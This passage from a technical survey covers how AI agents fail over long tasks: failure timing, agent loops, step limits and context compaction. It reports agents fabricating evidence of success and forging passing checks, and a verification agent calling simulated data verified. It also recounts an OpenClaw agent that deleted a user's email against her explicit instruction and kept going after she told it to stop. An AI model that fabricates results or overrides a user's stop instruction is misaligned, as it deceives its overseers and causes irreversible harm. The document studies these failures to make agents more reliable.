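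*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that a time-horizon curve that appears to show a falling failure rate could come from tasks with constant or even rising rates, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Measuring the curve more precisely cannot settle the question, but repeated runs of the same task can help. In the example, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks, as a constant rate predicts. If the failure rate rose within a task, two one-hour runs would both succeed more often than one two-hour run.

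Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate for five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the newer release, nine of ten leading models showed a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human participants. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Neither assumption can be confirmed from the data.

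Even a clear result would have two possible explanations: agents might become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or longer tasks might be harder for AI than their human times suggest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

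A constant failure rate is still a reasonable first guess for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon. The evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on is now weak. On balance, the controlled experiments suggest that it rises. In Mittal's long runs, for example, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But those experiments used simpler tasks and mostly weaker models than those in METR's newest data.

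### From a toy task to real work

A model's average accuracy per step does not determine its success rate on a longer job, so measuring accuracy on a simple task and raising it to the power of the number of steps does not reliably predict that rate. In a similar attempt, Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average accuracy of 61% per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging over models and tasks of very different difficulty might explain some of the gap, for the same reason that it misleads in time-horizon curves.

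Real work also lacks a fixed number of equal steps. An agent chooses its own actions, and a poor choice can make the job longer or harder. Several routes may lead to a correct result, and many mistakes are easy to undo. A coding agent that misspells a file name gets an error message and can try again, whereas the running-total task gives no feedback and counts any mistake as failure. Accuracy on that task can therefore make an agent look worse than it would be at real work.

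An estimate based on per-step accuracy can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and all the necessary facts, so their task leaves out failures caused by a bad plan or missing information. In the earlier invoice example, an agent with 99% accuracy per step should complete all four steps correctly about 96% of the time. But the harness cut the decisive line from the search result, so even a model that made no mistakes could give the wrong diagnosis.

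Self-conditioning probably also occurs outside the toy task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that a similar pattern appeared in about 20% of failures from GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% from WebShop and 48% from ALFWorld. They caution that whether a step in these tasks was correct is often a matter of judgement. The percentages also cover only failed runs, so they do not measure how often an agent makes an early mistake and still succeeds.

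Zhao suggests measuring this more directly by giving an agent the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and inserting errors at known points. That would separate the effect of hard tasks from that of rising risk, and show how often the agent recovers.

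## Where errors enter a run and when they show

In failed runs of coding agents, the error that decides the outcome usually comes early, and its first visible sign several steps later. The most detailed evidence comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a step-by-step analysis of the 1,184 failures among 1,794 collected runs. The decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half of the failed runs, but it took until about step 16 for half of them to show any sign of trouble.

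The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks in which automatic tests check only the final state of the machine. The researchers paired three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and the benchmark's own Terminus 2) with seven models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B. Newer models have since overtaken all seven. Each of the 21 combinations solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks, so the figures describe agents that failed most of their tasks.

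Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then read the whole run and decided the final labels. The two readers agreed closely, especially on timing (a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but some of that agreement may come from both of them reviewing Claude's draft. The study also leaves out runs that timed out or broke off, so it probably undercounts agents that ran out of time.

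### Three points in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues mark three steps in a failed run. The *decisive error* is the step that, in hindsight, determined that the run would fail. It need not be the first mistake, since the agent may have fixed earlier ones. *Lock-in* is the step after which the agent never correctly recovers. The last is the step where a sign of the problem first becomes visible, such as an error message or a failed check, and it can come before or after lock-in.

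| Point in the run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign, in runs that had one | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

Lock-in describes only what the agent went on to do. It does not prove that recovery was impossible, because the same agent might have recovered on another try.

The table seems to leave about five steps for a correction between the decisive error and lock-in. Yet when the researchers measured that gap in each run separately, the median was one step. Both figures can be right, because the difference between two medians is not the median of the differences. Five invented runs show how:

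| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Steps between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

The real runs varied just as widely. Lock-in came at the decisive error itself in 39% of them, one or two steps later in 17%, and three or more steps later in 44%. In 239 runs, about a fifth, recovery remained possible for more than ten steps. The median was one step, but most runs had either no time for a correction or at least three steps.

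The medians for the decisive error and the first visible sign are nine steps apart, but the typical delay between the error and the sign within a run could be longer or shorter.

### A `cd` command that went nowhere

One run by GPT-5 in Terminus 2 shows how an error can stay hidden. The agent had to build a website inside an existing Git repository, a project folder with a recorded change history.

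| Step | What the agent did | Output | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Searched for the repository and tried to move into it with `cd` | None | Still in `/app`, outside the repository (decisive error) |
| 6 | Asked Git for the current branch and tried to create a new one | None | Still outside, with the site about to go into `/app` (lock-in) |
| 7–22 | Wrote the pages of the site | No errors | Every page in the wrong folder |
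| 23 | Told Git to include the new files | An error: not a Git repository | The first visible sign |

The sign came 21 steps after the decisive error and 17 after lock-in. At step 2, the agent reasonably treated the lack of output as success, because `cd` also prints nothing when it works. The command may not have technically failed. It passed the folder name from the search to `cd`, and if the search found nothing, the name would have been a single dot, which stands for the current folder, so `cd` would have succeeded without moving anywhere.

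The lack of an error message at step 6 is harder to explain, since Git normally prints one when someone runs these commands outside a repository. If the harness failed to capture the message, that fault helped hide the agent's error. Either way, the command `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the problem at step 3.

The pages themselves could be free of errors. As with the altered counter in the previous section, each later step could be correct in itself and still extend the mistake.

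### Unchecked assumptions

Zhao and colleagues also classified what triggered each decisive error.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7 |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0 |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9 |
| Chose a reasonable approach but carried it out badly | 8.8 |
| Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8 |
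| Misread a command's output or an error message | 4.4 |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1 |
| Acted before making basic checks | 3.7 |
| Other | 0.6 |

False premises, neglected requirements, misread output, ignored evidence and premature actions together make up 57.9% of errors. The researchers call these errors *epistemic*, meaning that the agent had or could have got the information it needed but did not use it properly. Lack of knowledge or skill accounts for another 32.8%. Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and harness, at 44% to 80% of errors.

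Gemini 2.5 Pro adopted a false premise in a run where it had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It first tried `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This means only that the program is not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command, `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, produced the same message.

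The second command showed that the agent did have permission. In a command line, `&&` runs the second part only if the first part succeeds. The `sudo` error came from the second part, so the first part had already created the folder. The agent still built the shared folder inside its own home directory. The access rules it checked there were correct, but the folder was in the wrong place.

These categories describe the agent's behaviour, so they can miss a fault in the harness, such as the 20-line limit in the invoice example. An annotator would probably attribute that failure to an unverified assumption. The 57.9% is therefore not the share of failures that a more careful model would have avoided.

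### What agents did after lock-in

Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after lock-in. The researchers counted the steps after lock-in as wasted and sorted the runs by what took up most of those steps.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs (%) | Share of wasted steps (%) | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24 | 39 | 21 |
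| Gave up quickly | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15 | 29 | 17 |
| Claimed success on fabricated evidence | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Misdirected repairs wasted the most steps. The agent noticed a problem, misdiagnosed its cause, and kept trying plausible fixes based on that diagnosis. Together with repetition, these repairs accounted for 68% of all wasted steps in 39% of the runs.

In 71% of the successful runs, or about 433, the agent recovered from at least one error. All 1,184 failed runs contained a decisive error, so roughly 27% of the runs with an error still ended in success.

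Successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Part of this gap arises because agents in successful runs, which have no lock-in, had the whole run to respond, while many failed runs locked in early. The gap is still too wide to dismiss, and it suggests that better error messages will help only if agents act on them.

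Recoveries in successful runs were also shorter, taking a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for attempts in failed runs. Zhao and colleagues infer that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair. But some repairs may take longer because the problems are harder, and a limit would also cut off repairs that were about to work.

### Fabricated success

In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated success, claiming a result or a finished task and backing the claim with false evidence. This is higher than the 15% in the table because fabrication often accompanied another main activity. In 84% of cases, fabrication began at or after the lock-in step, which was also the median starting point.

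The researchers conclude that fabrication is a response to a run that can no longer succeed. The timing is consistent with this, but it would look much the same if fabrication sometimes caused the lock-in. An agent that invents a result and stops looking for a real one does not recover, so by definition the run locks in at that step.

A passing test does not rule out fabrication. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, including in some runs that the benchmark scored as solved. The researchers saw fabrication most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check to expose it.

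### Contrary evidence that agents did not use

Agents that work in teams also tend to go wrong early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failures on questions for general assistants. In those 88, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between fault and failure was 67% of the run, but only 5.5 steps, because many runs were short.

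In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the error entered. The agents rarely used it:

| What happened to the contrary evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
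| No agent received it | 1 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the 68 runs. In one of these runs, a verification agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually retried or made a new plan. This happened in 34 runs and never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the mistake.

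These results are less secure than those of Zhao and colleagues. Claude, a language model, did all of the annotation, and the researchers report no figures on agreement with human annotators. They did compare Claude's annotations with existing human labels for the Who&When runs, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude's step was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. It was earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11. This comparison gives some support to the finding about timing, but it doesn't test the figures on unused evidence.

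The sample also consists only of failures. When an agent acts on contrary evidence and corrects itself, the run often succeeds and never enters such a collection. So the 88% does not mean that agents ignore contrary evidence 88% of the time. Hindsight may raise the 72% as well, because a contradiction is easier to spot for a reader who knows that the run failed. (Some of the runs also ended in a crash of the harness, which a later section covers.)

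### How far the studies agree

In both studies, the decisive problem occurred in roughly the first quarter of a run, and the agents often had the information they needed. Wang and colleagues attribute 42% of the original faults to wrong decisions made with adequate information and another 11% to observations that an agent misread or dropped. Zhao and colleagues' results are similar, though the two studies' categories do not match exactly.

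The team study and the coding study count different behaviour as fabrication, so their findings seem to disagree. In the team study, fabrication was the original fault in 26% of runs. Agents invented a fact early on or gave a tool a placeholder, such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY`. In the coding study, fabrication mostly appeared after the run could no longer succeed, when agents invented evidence of success near the end.

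A third set of annotations shows that "early" depends on the task. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in runs from several benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the median first mistake was again at step 7, in failed runs with a median of 24 steps. The two results aren't independent, because both teams drew on CodeTracer, a public collection of runs that supplied 71% of the data for *Failure as a Process*. On SWE-bench, the median first mistake came at step 14, past the halfway point of failed runs with a median of 23 steps.

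Their definition may explain part of that difference. It counts a step as a mistake only if the agent commits to a decision, so reading a file does not qualify. An agent fixing a bug may spend many steps reading code before it commits to anything.

Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs still solved the task after a first mistake, close to the 27% calculated above. The rate was 72% for software engineering and 19% for Terminal-Bench, even though agents on the software engineering tasks overlooked their own mistakes more often. They suggest that failing tests caught what the agents missed. They describe these comparisons as provisional, and the tasks differed in other ways too.

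Errors also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. Self-conditioning, described in the previous section, could contribute to this, but an uncorrected mistake in the files or a hard stretch of the task would produce the same pattern. Still, about 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

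Outside coding, the timing of errors varies by product. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports, using 100 queries chosen to provoke unsupported claims. In OpenAI's and Gemini's products, more than 57% of the errors that later errors built on came in the first third of the run. Salesforce's open-source agent had fewer of these early errors, and more than 40% of its errors came late. Errors that later ones build on should be somewhat more common early in a run, because an early error has more steps left in which to spread.

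The same agents relied most on what they found first, and used fewer passages from later searches even when those searches returned more relevant material. This could explain why early mistakes persist in research tasks, since the agent finds the better evidence after it has largely settled on its answer.

### Restarting newer agents from a failed run

All of these timings depend on someone reading a record and judging which step mattered. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines a decisive error more strictly, as an action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success if everything afterwards had gone right. A reader can only estimate this, because the record does not show what would have happened after the correction.

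Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, produced those missing runs. They rebuilt the state of the files at different steps of a failed run, restarted the agent from there, and counted how often it succeeded. If *V*ₜ is the chance of success from step *t* with the remaining steps, the loss at that step is

*V*ₜ₋₁ − *V*ₜ.

In a failed run, the chance of success starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero, so the losses at each step add up to that rate. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss. In one run, step 6 was a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it.

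This study is the closest to a replication with newer models. Its main agent, Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, worked on SWE-bench Verified. Across 47 failed runs and 15,576 restarts, the largest loss came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the median was 27% across 60 failed runs. In 35 of the main agent's 47 runs, the largest loss came at or before the first edit, usually at a step where the agent was only reading. This supports the view that the wrong idea forms early and suggests that the later SWE-bench figure from Rahman and colleagues partly reflects their decision not to count reading.

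The restarts also showed a longer window for recovery than the one-step median suggests. The researchers set the point of no return where they could be confident that the chance of success had fallen below 15%, which came a median of six steps after the largest loss. The benchmark and models differ from those in *Failure as a Process*, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But lock-in may make the window look shorter than it was, because an agent can fail to recover in the one recorded run and still have a fair chance of recovering on another attempt.

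Many failures had no clear turning point. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half the loss. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of their failed runs. *Failure as a Process* reports a decisive error for every failure, which probably makes some gradual declines look more sudden than they were.

Labels made by reading a run also did poorly at finding the exact step where it went wrong. Shen and colleagues asked four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each run. At 64 of the 95 marked steps tested, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The same was true of 5 of 10 steps marked by a human annotator. This makes the exact step numbers in the other studies less trustworthy than the general finding that runs go wrong early, although it does not directly test those studies' labels, because a first mistake is not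 always the decisive one.

Restarting is also imprecise. In simulations based on the measured runs, the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. It also needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The researchers used only tasks with two to six successes in eight attempts, which left 21 of 150 for the main agent. Both agents use Qwen models in the same small harness, so the timing of errors in the strongest models of 2026 remains unmeasured.

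## Why loops run on or stop too early

In most harnesses, an agent loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. The model's output therefore determines when the work ends, even if the model has made a mistake. The loop runs on if the model keeps requesting tools after getting stuck, and it stops too early if the model gives a final answer before the task is done.

### How a loop ends

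Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK applies this rule. The OpenAI Agents SDK also requires the final text to have the type the developer asked for, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. Neither rule tests whether the answer is right. A reply that announces the next action but leaves out the tool call ends a run just as a finished answer does.

A bound is a fixed limit that applies whatever the model outputs, such as a maximum number of steps (which frameworks usually call "turns"), a time limit or a budget. Bounds matter most for tasks with no natural end. Anthropic warns that an agent without limits can run for a long time on a request like "improve this codebase".

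The length of a run gives some indication of whether it is stuck. Rombaut cites a study of three coding agents in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones, and another in which failed attempts used up to four times the resources. A limit should therefore stop more failures than successes, but it will also cut off some long runs that would have worked. The first study used models from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to where to set a limit today.

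### Limits that miss the loop

An agent with a limit can still loop forever if the limit doesn't cover the part that repeats. Suppose the invoice agent is limited to 10 steps, and a separate program checks each diagnosis and restarts the agent when it rejects one. The limit applies within each attempt, but nothing limits the number of attempts, so if the program rejects every diagnosis, it will keep restarting the agent forever.

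A limit may not stop an outer loop if the framework resets its counters between calls or messages. According to Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent*, the limits in Strands, an open-source agent framework from Amazon, apply to one call of the agent, and the counters reset at the next call. The Claude Agent SDK resets its turn count when it takes up a queued message, but its budget total accumulates across the conversation. A budget can therefore stop an outer loop that a turn limit would miss, as long as the loop stays in the same conversation.

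### Infinite loops in published code

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched public code for loops without an effective limit. They define an *infinite agentic loop* as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly actions, or keeps adding to the agent's stored state, with no effective limit. A feedback path is a route from an action's result back to the same action. Such a loop may well stop in practice because the model stops requesting tools, but it counts as infinite because nothing guarantees that it will stop.

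Their analyser, IAL-Scan, reads code without running it:

1. It translates code written for eight frameworks into a common set of elements, including loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored state, limits and exits.
2. It links these elements in a graph. The links include ones that do not appear as ordinary function calls, such as a framework passing a request to a tool.
3. It finds groups of elements that can all reach one another, since execution can go round such a group repeatedly.
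4. It keeps the groups that an agent can enter and that contain costly or state-growing actions, then checks whether a limit covers the whole repeating path. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters out doubtful candidates.

One of the loops it found is in Bisheng, an open-source platform for building LLM applications. The code connects Bisheng to models from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, and works like this:

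1. The code sends the message history to the model.
2. The model replies and gives the reason it stopped. If the reason is a tool call, the loop will continue.
3. If the model has requested a web search, the code adds the model's reply and a tool message to the history.
4. The code sends the longer history to the model, and the cycle repeats.

The code's `break` command ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tool requests in a single reply. If the first request is for something other than a web search, `break` runs before the code has added anything to the history, so the model receives the same history again. The outer loop has no limit on steps or time.

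This loop is also hard to control from outside because it sits inside a function that the rest of the program treats as one model call. A step limit in the surrounding agent would count the whole loop as a single step.

In another project, LiteRAG, the code asks the model for a plan until it gets one it can parse, and it discards the parsing errors. The loop would keep running for as long as the model produced malformed plans. Retries of this kind were the most common pattern, accounting for 17 of the 68 confirmed cases. Another 16 involved repeated tool calls, and 14 were agent conversations with no turn limit.

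### What the study could have missed

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python repositories, leaving out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. It flagged 74 loops that could run without end. Two of the researchers reviewed each report and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The other six loops had a limit that IAL-Scan failed to recognise, such as a counter outside the loop's own code. The reviewers worked from the code, so they did not observe any of the confirmed loops actually running without end.

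Precision is the share of reports that are correct. It does not account for unsafe loops that the analyser missed, so 47 in 6,549 is a minimum, not an estimate of how common the problem is. The researchers found seven missed cases by checking extra alerts from two other LLM-based methods. But they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so the other 6,285 had no second check.

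The filtering step also varies from run to run. Three runs started from the same 340 candidates and reported 74, 73 and 70 loops, of which 68, 64 and 60 were among the confirmed cases, so precision in the second and third runs was about 88% and 86%. IAL-Scan reads only Python, which excludes products such as Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. It also cannot find loops in which an agent makes no progress for reasons not visible in the code.

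### Detecting repetition

A harness can also look for signs that a run is stuck. Barbaste and colleagues found very different approaches in the production harnesses they studied:

| Harness | Response to repetition | Default limit on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Stops after five identical tool calls or ten identical pieces of text, and adds a model check after 30 turns | 100 |
| Hermes | Warns the model after two identical failures | 90 |
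| OpenCode | Asks the user after three identical calls in a row | None |
| Pi | None | None |

Gemini CLI computes a hash of each tool call, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the call changes. Comparing hashes takes almost no compute, but it misses loops in which the calls vary slightly, such as a search for `tax_rate` followed by one for `taxrate`. The later check by a language model can catch these loops, though it may also misjudge a run.

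Hermes can halt a run after eight identical failures, but that feature is off by default. The harness normally just adds a warning to the tool result, which leaves the decision with the model. The 90-step budget is then the firmer protection. (Steps that execute code through one particular tool do not count towards it.)

Repeated calls are sometimes correct, so it helps that OpenCode asks the user about them. An agent waiting for a long job to finish, for example, may need to run the same status command many times. The user can tell whether the agent is waiting or stuck, but only if they are there to answer. OpenCode's rule also misses an agent that alternates between two calls, a pattern that OpenHands checks for.

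Pi has no step limit, repetition check or cost cutoff, a deliberate choice according to its documentation. This design avoids false alarms and never cuts off long work. It suits a developer who is watching the terminal and can step in, but an unattended run depends entirely on the model to stop. Claude Code and Codex CLI have no automatic repetition check either, at least in the versions Barbaste and colleagues read.

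Even mini-SWE-agent now has a few limits. Recent versions end the run after a set number of consecutive replies without a recognisable command, and also have a time limit.

It is reasonable to check for repetition, since a study of three coding agents cited by Rombaut found that failing runs showed repetitive cycles that did not adapt to results. But *Failure as a Process* found that agents wasted more steps repairing the wrong problem than repeating themselves. An agent that tries one plausible fix after another issues a different command each time, so a check for identical calls would probably miss most runs of this kind.

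### Default limits in frameworks

Some frameworks limit the loop by default. OpenAI's *Runner* lists a default maximum number of turns for the part of the SDK that runs the loop. Tessl's copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0 gives that default as 10, though later versions may differ. LangGraph also has a default limit, which LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes as a way to prevent infinite loops. By contrast, Docker's *Budget* explains that runs in Docker's agent tool have no budget unless the developer sets one.

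| Framework | Default limit | What happens at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns in version 0.6.0 | The run raises an error, or a developer's handler supplies an answer |
| LangGraph | A maximum number of graph steps | The run raises an error |
| Claude Agent SDK | None | The run returns an error result with no final answer |
| Strands Agents | None | The run stops once the tools already requested have finished |
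| Docker Agent | None | The run stops and names the limit |

LangGraph's default limit counts steps through the graph that the developer has defined, so it would not count the turns of a loop inside a single node. Developers can raise the limit for any run. LangChain's troubleshooting page advises them to look for a cycle if they did not expect many steps, but notes that a complex graph may reach the limit naturally and gives 1,000 as an example of a higher limit. Raising the limit is the right response in that case, but if the graph has an unintended cycle, it only delays the error and makes it more expensive.

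### What a long loop costs

Each model call in a simple loop includes the whole history so far, so later calls cost more than earlier ones. Rombaut cites earlier work that calls this steady growth in the input to each call a "token snowball". (A token is the unit in which models read text and providers charge for it, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

If the instructions and task take up *b* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens, the input at call *i* is *b* + (*i* − 1)*g*. Adding this up over *n* calls gives

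total input = *bn* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2.

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 new tokens per step, the totals are:

| Steps | Input tokens in the last call | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 |
| 40 | 41,000 | 860,000 |
| 80 | 81,000 | 3,320,000 |

The 80-step run is eight times as long as the 10-step run but uses 51 times as much input. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the input would cost about 20 cents for 10 steps and $10 for 80.

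Prompt caching and compaction both reduce the cost in practice. With prompt caching, the provider charges less for text it has already processed in an earlier call, but the total number of tokens still grows with the square of the number of steps. If the harness uses compaction to keep the context below a fixed size, the total eventually grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

Without compaction, a step limit is a poor way to control spending, because doubling it from 40 to 80 nearly quadruples the maximum total input. A budget limits spending directly, but a run can still exceed it. The Claude Agent SDK can calculate the cost of a response only after it arrives, so the run can go over budget by that amount, plus whatever its subagents spend before they stop. An overshoot late in a run costs more, because each call has more input. In the example, the 80th call has more than seven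 times the input of the 10th.

### Stopping too early

A limit that prevents endless loops can also cut off useful work. Anthropic describes an agent that runs a test, reads two files, then fixes the code and runs the test again. It needs three turns with tool calls and a fourth for its final answer. A limit of two turns would stop it before the edit, while a limit of three would let it fix the code and pass the test, but the run would return an error instead of a final answer.

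A run that reaches its turn limit can lose its answer even when most of the work is done. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user describes being unable to retrieve either the final output or the last tool result after reaching the limit. The error also does not undo changes the agent has already made to files.

Some harnesses end with a closing message instead of stopping abruptly when an agent reaches its limit. Hermes makes one extra model call when its budget runs out, to summarise the work. If a user has set a step limit in OpenCode, the harness notifies the model when it reaches the limit that tools are no longer available. OpenAI's handler can return a prepared message instead of an error. In each case, the program that receives the text needs a signal that the agent ran out of steps, or it may treat a partial result as a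 finished one.

Perhaps more often, the model stops before the work is correct. An exit check, such as Hermes's verify-on-stop guard for code changes, is meant to prevent this by testing the result when the model gives its final answer. Barbaste and colleagues point out that checking once at the exit takes far fewer resources than checking after every edit.

The guard would not have helped in the invoice example, because that agent only read files and could have delivered its wrong diagnosis without triggering the check. Even when a check runs, its reliability depends on the evidence it accepts. Some agents fabricate evidence of success, as the previous section described, so a test run by the harness is safer than the model's report of one.

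An exit check that sends the model back to try again also needs its own limit on retries. Hou and colleagues found a check without one in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for other developers. To keep the assistant from ending on an empty answer, the code responds to any empty reply with no tool call by adding the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calling the model again. If the model keeps returning nothing, the loop never ends and the history keeps growing. Aider avoids this problem by limiting repair attempts.

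### Inputs that prolong a loop

Attackers can exploit a missing bound without access to the agent's code. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who can use only normal inputs, such as prompts, documents, web addresses or support tickets. Their content might cause repeated errors or lead the model to request more and more tool calls, so one request sets off a long series of model calls.

Of the 68 confirmed loops, 65 could run up costs and tie up the model service, and 19 could fill the model's context. The researchers got these figures by reading the code, not by carrying out attacks, so the figures do not measure how much an attack would cost. A loop may also do damage beyond the bill, since any tickets it creates or database writes it makes on each turn remain after the run ends.

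A bound on the repeating path limits the harm whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary bug, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise the hostile input. But a limit on each run does not stop an attacker from starting many runs, so each user or account also needs a spending limit.

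## How summaries, memory and saved state carry errors forward

An agent's mistake can outlast the context where it arose. The harness may copy it into a summary, a memory file or a checkpoint, and the agent's actions may leave it in files, databases and sent messages. A later step then starts from that copy, often without the output that would have exposed the mistake.

| Store | What goes into it | What can go wrong | When it affects the agent again |
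|---|---|---|---|
| Summary from compaction | A shorter version of the older context | An instruction disappears, or a guess becomes a fact | At every later model call in the session |
| Memory | Rules and facts for future sessions | A conclusion loses the evidence behind it | Usually at the start of later sessions |
| Checkpoint | Some of the state at one moment | The restored part no longer matches the rest | When a person or the harness restores it |
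| Outside world | Changed files, database entries, payments, messages | The effect remains after the agent's record of it has gone | Whenever later work depends on it |

### Seven ways to handle a full context

A model can read only a limited amount of text in one call, so long runs need compaction. Rombaut finds seven strategies in the 13 coding agents he studied, including no compaction at all.

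| Strategy | Example | What happens to older context |
|---|---|---|
| None | mini-swe-agent | It all stays, and the run crashes if the context overflows |
| Fixed rules | SWE-agent | The first and the most recent observations stay, and the harness cuts those in between |
| Separate histories | Prometheus | Each stage has its own messages, some of which the harness clears before a retry |
| Selection within a budget | Moatless Tools | The newest material goes in first, until the budget runs out |
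| Automatic summary | Codex CLI | A model summarises the history when it reaches a set size |
| Summary with a check | Gemini CLI | A further model call looks for important information that the summary lost |
| Summary on request | Cline | The model can decide when to summarise |

Unlike cutting text, which leaves the rest in its original words, summarizing rewrites the history and can make a weak conclusion look firm. In the invoice example, the context contained 20 search results, one of which set the tax rate to 8%. A summary might reduce this to "the tax rate is 8%". The model would then no longer have the only hint that some results were missing, which was that the search had returned exactly as many lines as the harness allows.

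Some harnesses try to limit these losses. OpenCode replaces old tool outputs with markers before summarising, leaving the most recent 40,000 tokens intact. Codex CLI restores the session's initial context after compaction, so standing instructions should survive better than an instruction the user adds halfway through. Gemini CLI uses an extra model call to check the summary, but the model may overlook the same detail it left out.

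Harnesses also differ in whether anyone can recover the original messages. Aider overwrites them with the summary. OpenHands keeps every event and changes only the version it sends to the model, so a developer can later compare the full history with what the model received.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her X posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent began deleting anyway and continued after she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to her computer and kill the processes.

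Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If her explanation is right, those weeks of testing were weak evidence of how the workflow would perform on the real task, because the test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction.

Reports of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the agent's message afterwards mentioned hundreds of emails. The cause is also less certain than many retellings suggest. Yue had earlier removed instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she might have missed one and had not figured that part out. A lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after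 her later messages.

When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is poor evidence that compaction preserved the instruction, because her question had just restated it.

### How much compaction costs

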